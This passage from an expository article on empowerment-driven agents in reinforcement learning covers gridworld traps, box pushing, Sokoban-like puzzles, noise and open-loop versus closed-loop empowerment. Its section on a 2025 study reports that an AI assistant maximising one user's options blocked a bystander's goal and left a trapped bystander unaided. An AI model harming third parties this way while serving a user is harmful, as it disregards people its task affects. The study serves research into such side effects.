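The two agents use the same measure, horizon and world model, but choose actions by different rules. A greedy agent chooses its next move by how much empowerment it would have afterwards. The player with m = 0 chooses a sequence by how much it contributes to the empowerment the player has now. Suppose each agent is beside a single pit on an otherwise open grid, with n = 1. The greedy agent avoids the pit because its empowerment would be zero there and 2.32 bits in each of the other four cells it could occupy. The m = 0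 player steps into the pit one time in five, because it rates all five outcomes equally.

The ghost experiment did not include a greedy agent, but in the games with n = 1 the player chooses a single action by forecasting what it could do in the next m steps, which is almost what a greedy agent with horizon m does. The main difference is that a greedy agent gives each first action full credit for a later state, even if other first actions also lead there. The player survived longer with larger m, which suggests that a greedy agent with a long enough horizon would also flee the ghosts, though nobody has shown this in this maze.

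A greedy agent does best when empowerment declines gradually on the way to the trap. In Anthony's example of a pole balanced on a cart, empowerment decreases as the pole leans further and reaches zero once the cart can no longer stop it from falling. An agent that keeps choosing the next state with the highest empowerment therefore holds the pole up. At the fork, empowerment does not decline gradually. X has the highest one-step empowerment of the three places, and the agent can detect that choosing X gives up the room only if its horizon is long enough to include more of the room.

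### Risking the trap

Avoiding a trap isn't always the best way to keep options open, as Anthony found with an old gambling puzzle. A gambler with a whole number of coins bets repeatedly, with a 40% chance of winning the stake each time and a 60% chance of losing it. The aim is to reach 16 coins before going bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a trap, because a gambler without coins can't bet. Small stakes delay bankruptcy, but they make it more likely because every bet is unfavourable. A gambler who starts with eight coins and bets one at a time has about a 4% chance of reaching the target, compared with 40% for one who stakes all eight.

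Anthony added what he calls a paradise state instead of explicitly rewarding the agent for reaching the target. An agent that reaches the target enters this state and wins every bet from then on. Its empowerment there is high because it can predict the results of its bets and because a larger balance lets it choose from more stakes.

With n = 1 and m = 2, the soft-horizon agent mostly bet everything it had, and its bets were optimal for 9 of the 15 possible balances. With m = 3, it followed bold play, a strategy already proved optimal, in which the gambler bets everything or just enough to reach the target. For each setting, all 100 runs produced the same policy.

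Forecasting one more step thus turned a mediocre policy into an optimal one. In the maze, a longer forecast made the agent run from the trap, but here it made the agent risk bankruptcy more effectively. The difference comes from the rules that Anthony supplied. He designed paradise to have high empowerment, so the result shows that the method can pursue a goal expressed as control, but not what the agent would have done if the target had offered no control.

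## Pushing boxes without losing options

A box in a gridworld can block the agent's way, but if the agent can push the box and sense where it is, every position of the box adds to the outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can push but not pull can also lose those outcomes permanently, for example by pushing the box into a corner. Box worlds are a natural place to look for cautious behavior because the agent can make the harmful move at any time, and the only harm is the loss of later options.

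### One box on an open grid

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on their infinite grid and mapped five-step empowerment around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's. Without a box, every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
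| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box slightly lowers empowerment nearby because it is in the way. An agent directly beside it loses three of its 61 reachable cells. These are the box's own cell and the two farthest cells in the row behind the box, which are out of range because the detour takes two extra moves. An agent diagonally next to the box loses only the box's own cell, since it can reach everything else without a detour.

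Sensing a fixed box makes no difference, because its position never changes. Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent without a box sensor could still infer that something in the world had changed, because some of its actions would have different results.

A pushable box has the opposite effect. The agent can still reach the same 61 cells, but it can now reach some of them with the box in different places, and its sensor can distinguish these outcomes. The highest value on the map, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. Klyubin and colleagues call the box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". If the agent can't sense the box, empowerment is the same everywhere, because a box that moves whenever it is pushed never affects where the agent can go.

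Anthony concludes from this experiment that empowerment identifies objects that an agent can manipulate. The map shows why a greedy agent would walk up to the box, but it can't show whether the agent would push the box carefully. An infinite grid has no corners, so the agent can always walk round the box and push it back, which takes five moves. The grid is also the same everywhere, and a push leaves the agent in the same position relative to the box. Its empowerment therefore doesn't change, and a greedy agent has no reason either to push the box or to leave it alone.

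### A box that can get stuck

In a corridor with closed ends, an agent can permanently lose options by pushing a box. This example is a new calculation, not a published experiment. The corridor is one cell wide and six cells long, with the agent in cell 3 and the box in cell 4. The agent can move left, move right or stand still, and it senses both positions. It can't get past the box, so it can push the box only to the right and can never bring it back. The table shows how many combinations of agent and box positions the agent can reach after each possible first move.

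| Horizon n | Stay beside the box | Push it to cell 5 | Step back to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

At a horizon of three, a greedy agent stays beside the box because it can reach eight states from there, compared with seven after a push and six after a retreat. If it starts at the left end of the corridor, it walks up to the box and stops without pushing. People have this behaviour in mind when they describe empowerment as keeping options open.

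At a horizon of one, the agent is indifferent to the first push, since all three moves lead to states with a count of 3. It refuses only the last push, from cell 5 to cell 6, because with the box against the end wall it could only stand still or step back, a count of 2. A one-step agent that breaks ties at random will eventually push the box once, then stop just before the box gets stuck.

Even with a long horizon, the agent has reason to be cautious about pushing the box. At n = 8, it can reach every remaining state from anywhere to the left of the box, so the number of reachable states is the same whether it stands beside the box or steps back. A push still reduces that number from 12 to 9, because the agent can never again reach the three states with the box in cell 4.

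The greedy rule matters as much as the horizon. With the same map and n = 3, an agent using the sequence rule is equally likely to end in any of the eight states it can reach, and it has moved the box in five of them. If it keeps drawing new sequences, it eventually pushes the box to the wall. The sensor also matters. An agent that sensed only its own position could reach five cells within three steps after any of the three first moves, so it would have no reason to avoid the first push.

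### A doorway with a box in front of it

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto marked targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an 8 × 8 version with four boxes and four targets, and notes that moving boxes to the wrong places can make a level unsolvable. The game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

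*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) gives two examples of Sokoban traps: a box in a corner, and a box against a wall from which it can't reach any target. A box in a corner is stuck wherever the targets are. A box against a wall may be harmless, because the player can often still push it along the wall, perhaps to a target. An agent with no targets can't tell whether a box against a wall is trapped in this sense, and can only count how many positions the box can still reach.

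Anthony and colleagues tested their soft-horizon method in two worlds modelled on Sokoban, but removed the targets so that the player had no goal. In the smaller world, a box blocks the doorway between the player's room and another. The player can move in four directions but can't choose to stand still. If it tries to push a blocked box, neither moves and the step is used up. Anthony and colleagues expected that most people would first move the box out of the way if told that an unknown task would follow after four steps.

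For each of the 256 four-step sequences (n = 4), the method forecast what the player could do in three further steps (m = 3). It then sorted the sequences into two groups by how similar their futures were and kept the best one from each group. The researchers asked for two sequences partly to see whether the method would find both ways of clearing the door, pushing the box left and pushing it right. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times because the grouping starts at random.

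The method found a different pair of strategies. It treated clearing the doorway to the left and clearing it to the right as one strategy, and blocking the doorway as the other. In 48.1% of the results the player cleared the doorway, and in 47.2% it pushed the box into the doorway, which blocked its own way through. The rest were nearly identical, except that the player ended one cell farther from the box.

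The method kept the blocking push because it had to keep one sequence from each group. It can select a sequence for leading to a different future from the others, even if that future offers fewer options. Using a single group, as Anthony and colleagues did in the maze with the ghosts, would have shown which strategy scored higher. With two groups, the result shows that the method can distinguish clearing from blocking, but not that it would avoid blocking.

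They then raised the forecast from three steps to five and left everything else unchanged. In 92.7% of the results, the player now stood in the cell below the box and hadn't moved it. They calculated that the player's empowerment in that cell is log₂ 38, or 5.25 bits, compared with log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits, if it clears the doorway straight away. From below the box, the player can still push it to either side later. The blocking push made up at most 7.3% of the results.

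Looking two steps further ahead thus changed the player's preferred action from moving the box to leaving it alone. Clearing the doorway to either side was sensible, so the player is postponing a choice between two good moves rather than avoiding a mistake. Meanwhile, the doorway stays blocked, whereas the researchers expected a person to clear it. The experiment stopped after four steps, so it doesn't show how long the player would wait. If the player chose again from the cell below the box, it would still prefer to wait, by 38 states to 31.

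### Three boxes and 268 million sequences

The larger world has three boxes, each in its own small puzzle room off the main room where the player starts. Each box has only one route out, and a wrong push can leave it permanently stuck. The player plans 14 steps ahead with four actions per step, which gives about 268 million sequences but only 229 different end states. Of these sequences, 13 fully recover a box, six for each of the two upper boxes and one for the lower box.

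Anthony and colleagues kept four 14-step sequences per run, forecast five further steps, and repeated the calculation 100 times. They counted a recovery as partial if it was one step short of full.

| Box | Full recovery | Full or partial recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (upper left) | 81% of runs | 93% |
| 2 (upper right) | 43% | 53% |
| 3 (lower) | 69% | 82% |

"Full" means the fullest recovery possible in 14 steps, which differs between boxes. The player could later return only box 1 to its starting position. The player can't get box 2 through the doorway of its room in 14 steps, so even a full recovery leaves it inside. Anthony and colleagues take box 2's low rate as a sign that the horizon has to be long enough. This is plausible, since the benefit of freeing box 2 comes mostly after the fourteenth step, and the method can account for that benefit only through the forecast.

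The rates are far above chance. Only one sequence fully recovers box 3, and it leads to one of the 229 end states. A program that kept four end states at random would include that one in 1.7% of runs, compared with 69% for the soft-horizon method. The method's four sequences included a full recovery for each of the three boxes in 35% of runs, and for at least two boxes in 58%. Together with the rates in the table, these figures imply that every run included a full recovery of at least one box.

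The four sequences behind these percentages are alternatives that all begin from the same position, and the player can carry out only one of them, so the percentages aren't game scores. A run that "recovers" all three boxes has found a separate way to free each box, but it hasn't freed all three. After recovering box 1, the player would have to plan again from its new position. The researchers didn't play the puzzle through to see whether the player would free the remaining boxes or get one stuck.

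The repertoires also contain pushes that lead to no recovery. The kept sequences moved every box in every run, yet in 47% of runs box 2 didn't reach even a partial recovery. Some of those sequences may have stopped partway along the right route, while others may have left the box stuck. The recovery rates don't distinguish between these cases, so they can't show how often the method keeps a sequence that leaves a box stuck. They are still good evidence that the method can pick out rare, useful pushes from a huge number of alternatives.

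### Boxes, keys and lava in images

Observing an agent that follows a decision rule step by step is a more direct test. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built such agents and gave them images of the grid instead of a list of coordinates. They used neural networks to estimate empowerment because the number of states grows very quickly once objects can move. An agent alone in a 20 × 20 room can occupy 400 positions. With one box there are 159,600 combinations of positions, and with four identical boxes there are about 4 × 10¹¹.

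Their estimate comes from a lower bound on mutual information:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s, s′)

Here A is a sequence of actions, s the starting state and s′ the final state. The decoder q is a network that infers the sequence from the two states. Suppose an agent picks one of four sequences with equal probability, and two of them lead to one place and two to another. H(A) is then 2 bits. The best decoder can only narrow the sequence down to two candidates, so the second term is −1 bit. The total is 1 bit, which is the correct value for two distinguishable outcomes, and a worse decoder would give a lower total.

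Mohamed and Rezende used a horizon of five steps throughout. They first compared their estimates with exact values in rooms without movable objects, with at most 400 states. Both were highest at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a two-room world, where their correlation was 1.00. For a greedy agent, this agreement matters more than the precise number of bits, because the agent's choices depend only on which state scores higher.

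They then repeated an experiment by Salge and colleagues, mapping empowerment in a room with different contents. When the room was empty, empowerment was nearly uniform except close to the walls. It was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one. With four movable boxes in a row, it was highest around the boxes. The pattern matches the 2005 maps, this time in a room with walls.

Using an image that shows the boxes is a choice of sensor, equivalent to the version of the 2005 experiment in which the agent senses the box. Mohamed and Rezende argue that working from images avoids the problem of choosing what the agent senses, because the agent takes account of every object it can see. But if the image left the boxes out, the agent would lose its reason to approach them.

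The box maps also lack the exact check used for the static rooms. Mohamed and Rezende explain that methods which list every state soon become infeasible when objects can move. But at a horizon of five, an agent with five actions has only 3,125 possible sequences from any starting position, so a program could have computed the exact value for each cell without listing all the states. The box maps do agree with earlier maps, which is reassuring but a weaker test than comparing them with exact values.

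They use the greedy rule to choose actions. They acknowledge that it ignores an action's effects beyond the horizon, and suggest value iteration as a natural improvement. They also considered the sequence rule, but warn that it makes the agent's behaviour vary a lot.

When a locked door separates two rooms, empowerment is highest around the key until the agent picks it up, and then highest near the door. A greedy agent that is close enough to the key would therefore fetch it and then go to the door, without a reward for either.

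In one maze, lava flows from the bottom and eventually fills everything unless the agent builds a wall across the entrance to one of the corridors. The agent has nine actions, including laying bricks. At each step it compares the nine resulting states, and it ends up building the wall and surviving. In another world, it uses bricks to stop lava flowing along a corridor.

### Do such agents refuse blocking moves?

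In the lava experiment, the agent closes off a passage because it would soon have no options if the passage stayed open. This is a counterexample to any general claim that empowerment-seeking agents avoid blocking moves. A greedy agent makes a blocking move if it expects to have more empowerment afterwards than it would after any other action.

The narrower claim, that such agents decline pushes that would reduce their options, has some support, but less than the box experiments might suggest. The maps from 2005 and 2015 show where empowerment is high, but neither shows an agent deciding whether to push. The Sokoban-like experiments show which sequences the soft-horizon method keeps, and in the doorway world with m = 3 it kept the blocking push. The corridor is the clearest case of an agent declining to push. This follows from the counts, but only if the agent senses the box, follows the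 greedy rule and has a horizon long enough for the push to lower the count.

Even then, refusing to push isn't always sensible. If the agent starts in cell 1 of the same six-cell corridor and the box starts in cell 2, the agent has only one cell to itself and can leave it only by pushing the box. These counts are again a new calculation.

| Horizon n | Stay in cell 1 | Push the box to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
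| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 |

At horizons of up to five steps, a greedy agent pushes the box and gains room to move. At six and seven steps, it is indifferent. At eight or more steps, it stays in cell 1 forever, because it could reach all 15 states of the corridor in that time, and any push would permanently remove its current state from that set.

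A longer horizon made the agent more careful in the first corridor, but here it makes the agent useless. The count doesn't reflect that hardly anyone would want to keep the state it protects, in which the agent is shut in at the end of a corridor. Discounting later outcomes would reduce this effect, but the programmer would still have to choose the discount.

An agent that refuses every irreversible push couldn't solve most Sokoban levels, since solving a level may require putting a box where the player can't retrieve it. Refusing such pushes is reasonable while the agent has no task. Once it has one, it has to accept some of them to reach the goal, and empowerment alone doesn't specify when.

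### When the options belong to someone else

The counts so far cover only the options of the agent pushing the boxes, but a box that leaves that agent's options intact may be in another agent's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes. Each grid has an AI assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell and get a new goal when they arrive. The assistant learns to help the user, and its objective doesn't include the bystander.

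In one version, the assistant follows the discounted-sum rule, but its reward is the user's effective empowerment instead of its own. In the other, it infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. Yang and colleagues count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

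| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one of the worst layouts for the push-only assistant, a version maximising the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal cell for the rest of the episode while the bystander tried and failed to reach it. An assistant that inferred the user's goal didn't do this.

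Assistants that could pull boxes as well as push them, and so could undo their mistakes, disempowered the bystander slightly more often than those that could only push, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The table therefore doesn't support blaming the irreversible pushes. Being able to reverse a move doesn't help the bystander if the assistant has no reason to reverse it. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but left it there because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

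When the assistant could only push boxes, one that tried to raise the user's empowerment left the bystander worse off than a random assistant would have in 43% of layouts. The way the layouts were built may affect this figure. The generator places some boxes next to the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's path, so helping the user often means moving boxes into space the bystander might need. The experiment shows that raising one agent's options can reduce another's, but the rates apply only to grids built like these.

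Yang and colleagues also measure something narrower than the empowerment in the 2005 maps. Their program tries each first action, lets everyone move at random for the remaining two of three steps, and estimates how much information the first action gives about the agent's final position. It doesn't search for the best sequence of actions. It records the agent's position but not the positions of the boxes, so a box affects the measure only by getting in the way. Being able to push a box to several places, which accounted for nearly two extra bits on the open grid, adds nothing to this measure.

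One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum of both, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. This helped the bystander reach its goals more often, but made the user less successful. The researchers gave the two people equal weight, but point out that there is no established way to decide whose options should come first.

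## Handling noise

In a noisy world, where the agent may slip or another agent may get in its way, counting reachable states no longer measures control, because the agent may reach some states only by chance. Noise can even raise the count. If a random push follows every step, the agent can end up in more cells but has less influence over which one.

Noise can lower an agent's empowerment even when the agent can still reach the same places. In a world with two rooms and two actions, the left action always takes the agent to room A and the right action always takes it to room B. If the agent uses both actions equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its destination. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose that a fair coin flip before every move decides whether the two results swap. Each action then leads to either room with probability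 one half, so knowing the action leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty and the empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If the results swap with probability ε, the empowerment is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| How often the results swap | Reachable rooms | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 1 |
| 10% of moves | 2 | 0.53 |
| 25% of moves | 2 | 0.19 |
| 50% of moves | 2 | 0 |
| Always | 2 | 1 |

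If the results swap in one move out of ten, empowerment already falls by almost half a bit. If they always swap, the agent has full control again, because it can choose the opposite action.

### A wall between two rooms

Anthony and colleagues tested whether an agent would avoid a place where it can't predict the results of its actions. The agent starts on top of a wall between two rooms. It can step down to the east or west but can't climb back up. It has no action for staying still, but trying to move north or south along the wall leaves it in place. The agent used the soft-horizon method with n = 2 and m = 2 and kept a single sequence.

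For comparison, they wrote a program that maximises mobility, which Othello players count. For each two-step sequence, this program estimates how many places the agent could reach in two more steps, averaging over the sequence's possible results. It picks the sequence with the highest average and breaks ties at random. They ran each method 1,000 times without noise and 1,000 times with noise in the east room.

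| Where the chosen sequence leads | Soft horizon, no noise | Mobility, no noise | Soft horizon, noise in the east | Mobility, noise in the east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells into the east room | 51.8% | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Two cells into the west room | 48.2% | 7.7% | 100% | 8.8% |
| East room, next to the wall | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 18.1% |
| West room, next to the wall | 0% | 25.7% | 0% | 30.2% |
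| Still on the wall | 0% | 34.2% | 0% | 35.5% |

Without noise, the mobility program left the agent on the wall or right next to it in 85% of runs. Moving farther away brought no gain, because the agent can reach nine states in two steps from every position in the table. Two-step empowerment is also the same at every position: log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The soft-horizon agent moved away from the wall only because of how its forecast distributes credit.

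The noise reshuffled the directions in the east room. In each run there was a 50% chance that north would move the agent south, south would move it east, east would move it west and west would move it north. The agent couldn't know in advance whether this had happened. The soft-horizon agent now went west every time.

Within a run, each action still had only one result, so the mobility program counted nine states whether or not the directions had changed. The empowerment calculation treats the change as unknown, so each of the four actions has two equally likely results. This lowers one-step empowerment in the open part of the east room from 2 bits to 1.

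The share of the mobility program's runs that ended in the east room fell from 32.4% to 25.5%. Anthony and colleagues say that the program's choices did not change significantly, but this drop is larger than chance would normally produce in 1,000 runs. The program still sent the agent into the unpredictable room about a quarter of the time, so the contrast between the methods remains.

The experiment doesn't show how much space the agent would give up to avoid noise, because the west room was as good as the east room had been. In a new calculation, the reshuffling lowers two-step empowerment in the open part of the east room from 3.17 bits to 2.14. If the west room were a closet with only four cells, it would offer at most 2 bits, and a greedy agent comparing the two rooms would choose the noisy one.

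### Fixed plans in a dangerous grid

An agent in the east room could find out which directions apply by making one move and looking at the result. The standard definition of empowerment does not account for this because it assumes open-loop control, where the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, designed a "dangerous" gridworld in which this assumption matters much more. A narrow corridor leads into an open square with two types of cell, arranged like the colours on a chessboard. The only valid moves are left and right on one type, and up and down on the other. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to a corner of the world, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Over a few steps, the corner has almost the same effect as a trap.

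Valid moves also fail at random, leaving the agent where it was. A successful move puts the agent on the other type of cell. An agent that can see its position chooses a valid action for the cell it is on, but an agent with a fixed plan doesn't know which type of cell it will be on when it takes its next action.

For example, suppose moves fail one time in five. The safest fixed plan alternates between sideways and vertical moves. Its first action is always safe, but each later action is safe only if the previous move succeeded.

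| Actions taken | Chance that the best fixed plan has avoided the corner | Chance for an agent that looks before each move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% |
| 4 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 33% | 100% |

Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. Empowerment was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, because almost every long sequence ends in the same corner and the sequences become harder to tell apart by their results. In most noiseless worlds, by contrast, a longer horizon brings more states within reach.

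An agent that seeks high open-loop empowerment would therefore stay in the corridor. Gregor and colleagues also trained an agent with what they call options, which are policies that choose each action after seeing the current state. It learned to travel to different places in the square. For such an agent, the number of cells within reach grows roughly with the square of the option's length. (They say this of empowerment itself, but in bits empowerment is the logarithm of that number and grows much more slowly.)

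They argue that nobody should use open-loop policies, "even to measure empowerment". They compare the open-loop agent to someone who plans every step or turn of a trip across a city and then sets off without looking. That person would almost certainly get run over or crash, yet people cross cities quite safely. The objection applies when the world is noisy and the agent can see what happens along the way, but the conclusion is too broad. The open-loop value is the right one for an agent that can't observe anything until its sequence is finished, and in a world without noise, reacting doesn't let the agent reach any more cells.

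### How much reacting can add

Gregor and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent in ordinary grids, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. They reported empowerment as an effective number of reachable states, which is 2 raised to the power of the empowerment in bits.

| World | Sequence or option length | Open-loop agent | Closed-loop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
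| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world, the agent that could react had almost ten times as many effective states as the agent with a fixed plan. The reacting agent can correct for a push by continuing towards its target, whereas errors accumulate under a fixed plan. The open-loop values rose slightly when the sequences got longer on the same grid, so the decline in the dangerous grid requires both noise and a place where a misplaced action can trap the agent.

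These numbers are estimates from trained agents. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that the training method's reward is biased in noisy worlds, which can seriously reduce the empowerment the agent achieves. The sizes of the gaps are therefore uncertain, but their direction matches the theory, because closed-loop empowerment can't be lower than open-loop empowerment.

### Defining empowerment for an agent that reacts

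The two rooms also show what an agent gains by reacting to what it observes. Suppose the coin decides only once, before the first move, whether the actions' results swap for good. An agent that fixes its moves in advance can't tell which room it will finish in, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits at any horizon. If it instead looks around after its first move, it learns how the coin landed and can choose its room from the second move on, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

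Ordinary mutual information between actions and observations can't measure an agent's control over what it observes, because it also reflects how observations influence actions. For example, suppose a lamp turns red or green at random, and the agent then presses a button of the same colour. The lamp's colour and the agent's choice of button share 1 bit of information, even though the buttons do nothing.

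Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, leaves out this influence of the world on the agent:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions up to time t carry about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already gave. In the lamp example, every term is zero. Capdepuy used directed information to define closed-loop empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) adopt his version in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* because it is more general. They show that mutual information splits exactly into the agent's influence on its observations and the observations' influence on the agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also base their closed-loop version on directed information.

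Another solution is to make the agent choose a skill instead of a sequence of actions. The actions within a skill can depend on what happens, but the agent chooses the skill before anything happens. The information shared between the choice of skill and the final state can therefore only come from the agent's influence on the world. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues write a skill as

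π(a | s, z; s₀)

which is the probability of action a in the current state s, given the skill's label z and the state s₀ where the skill began. In the dangerous grid, one skill could be to go right wherever sideways moves are valid and up everywhere else. It carries the agent diagonally across the square however often its moves fail, which no fixed sequence can do.

Skills also handle reshuffled directions if the agent can observe the change. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) considers two states that differ only in which action produces which outcome. Skill learning finds skills that take whichever action produces the same outcome in each state, so the agent loses no control when the actions are relabeled. In the wall experiment, by contrast, the agent couldn't see the change until it had moved.

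*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still defines a single agent's empowerment over open-loop action sequences. This definition can also be good enough in practice. Schneider and colleagues pre-trained agents with five-step empowerment over action sequences in a version of their gridworld where the agent sometimes slipped sideways, and these agents still learned their later goals faster than agents without pre-training.

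In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues compared their closed-loop method with two methods that seek high open-loop empowerment, one of them by Mohamed and Rezende. When all the variables counted towards empowerment, the simulated walking robot trained with the closed-loop method went to the central area of the arena, while robots trained with the other two methods barely moved. This fits the argument for skills, but the methods also differ in how they learn and represent the world, so the comparison can't show that reacting to the current state made the difference. A fairer test would train two versions of the same method, one of which doesn't give the skills the current state.

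### Telling a trap from a blind plan

An agent may stay out of a region because the region is a trap. It may also stay out of a region that is safe for an agent that watches where it is going, but has low empowerment only because the calculation assumes that the agent won't observe anything as it moves. We can't tell which from the agent's behaviour alone.

The most direct check is to calculate open-loop and closed-loop empowerment for the same place, with and without noise, while keeping the horizon, sensor and outcome the same. If the closed-loop version counted whole routes and the open-loop version counted only end states, the closed-loop value could be higher even if reacting made no difference. The table shows the results for three simple cases at a horizon of two or more steps.

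| Place | Open-loop, in bits | Closed-loop, in bits | Without noise, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rooms, with a coin toss before every move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two rooms, with one coin toss at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pit is a trap. With a coin toss before every move, the agent isn't stuck, but it can't control where it goes, and watching doesn't help. The low score comes from the assumption of a fixed plan only in the last case. The dangerous square is mostly like the last case, although it also has a real hazard in the corner. An agent with a faulty position sensor would be sensible to stay out of the square, because it couldn't tell which actions were valid.

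When an exact closed-loop calculation takes too much computation, a researcher can train an agent to travel to chosen cells in the region and see whether it succeeds. The options that Gregor and colleagues trained provide this kind of evidence that the square isn't a trap. Failure would be weaker evidence of a trap, because the agent might not have learned well enough.

The same check could be useful for worlds with several agents. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) found that interacting with another agent lowers an agent's empowerment if it can't accurately predict what the other will do. Agents that maximised their empowerment therefore avoided hitting each other, without being given a rule against collisions. An agent that could watch the other and step aside might lose less control and not need to keep as far away.

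In the wall experiment, the noisy room is worse, but the open-loop calculation exaggerates the difference. A new calculation puts two-step empowerment in the open part of the east room at 3.17 bits without noise, 2.14 bits with the possible reshuffling, and 2.58 bits with the possible reshuffling if the agent can observe the result of its first move. Observing recovers less than half of the loss because the agent has to use one of its two moves to learn which directions apply. With ten steps and enough open space, it could make a test move, step back and still have eight moves under full control, so it would lose at most 0.58 of the 6.92 bits it would have without noise. The agent was right to choose the west room when the two rooms were otherwise equal, but if it could react to what it observed, a somewhat larger east room would be the better choice with ten steps.

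## Testing whether the agent looks ahead

An agent that waits in a doorway or refuses to push a box into a corner seems to look ahead, but looking ahead can mean three things. The reach of the measure is the number of future steps that affect a state's score. The reach of the rule is the number of moves the agent considers before it acts. Patience is the agent's willingness to pass through states with lower empowerment to reach a better one, when it could have stayed where it was.

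| Decision rule | Reach of the measure | Reach of the rule | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | n steps | one move | none |
| Sequence | n steps | n moves, without comparing how good the end states are | none, because it ignores losses |
| Soft horizon | m steps beyond each sequence | n moves | for up to n moves |
| Discounted-sum | n steps | about 1/(1 − γ) moves | as much as γ allows |

A greedy agent chooses among the states it can reach next. If they all have lower empowerment than its current state, it picks the one with the smallest loss. This drop doesn't show that the agent is looking ahead, because it had no way to avoid a loss.

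Some of the earlier experiments changed m, which sets how far the measure reaches, without changing the decision rule. The agent survived longer in the maze with the ghosts when m was larger, and raising m from three to five made the player leave alone the box in front of the doorway.

### A bridge over lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) combined a long horizon with the greedy rule. Its Minecraft-like world resembles the one in the 2018 tree-search tests, and the agent has the same 12 actions. The agent can carry one block at a time and climb one block when it moves.

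To score each state the agent could reach in one action, the program runs 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counts the different positions where the agent ends up. The count includes only the agent's own position, so moving a block affects the score only if it changes where the agent can go. An exact count would cover 12¹⁵ sequences from each state, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

In the bridge experiment, a stream of lava divides a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and the agent starts in the smaller part. It dies if it is next to lava, and it gets no reward for building, crossing or staying alive. Agents usually took a block of earth one cell back from the stream, placed it over the middle of the lava and crossed to the larger part. Nearly all built a bridge straight away, and their behaviour diverged only afterwards.

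This looks like planning, because picking up a block seems pointless unless the agent is going to place it and walk across. That reading is partly right. The 15-step sequences used to compute the score can include ones in which the agent places a block and crosses, so the program can simulate a crossing before the agent picks up its first block.

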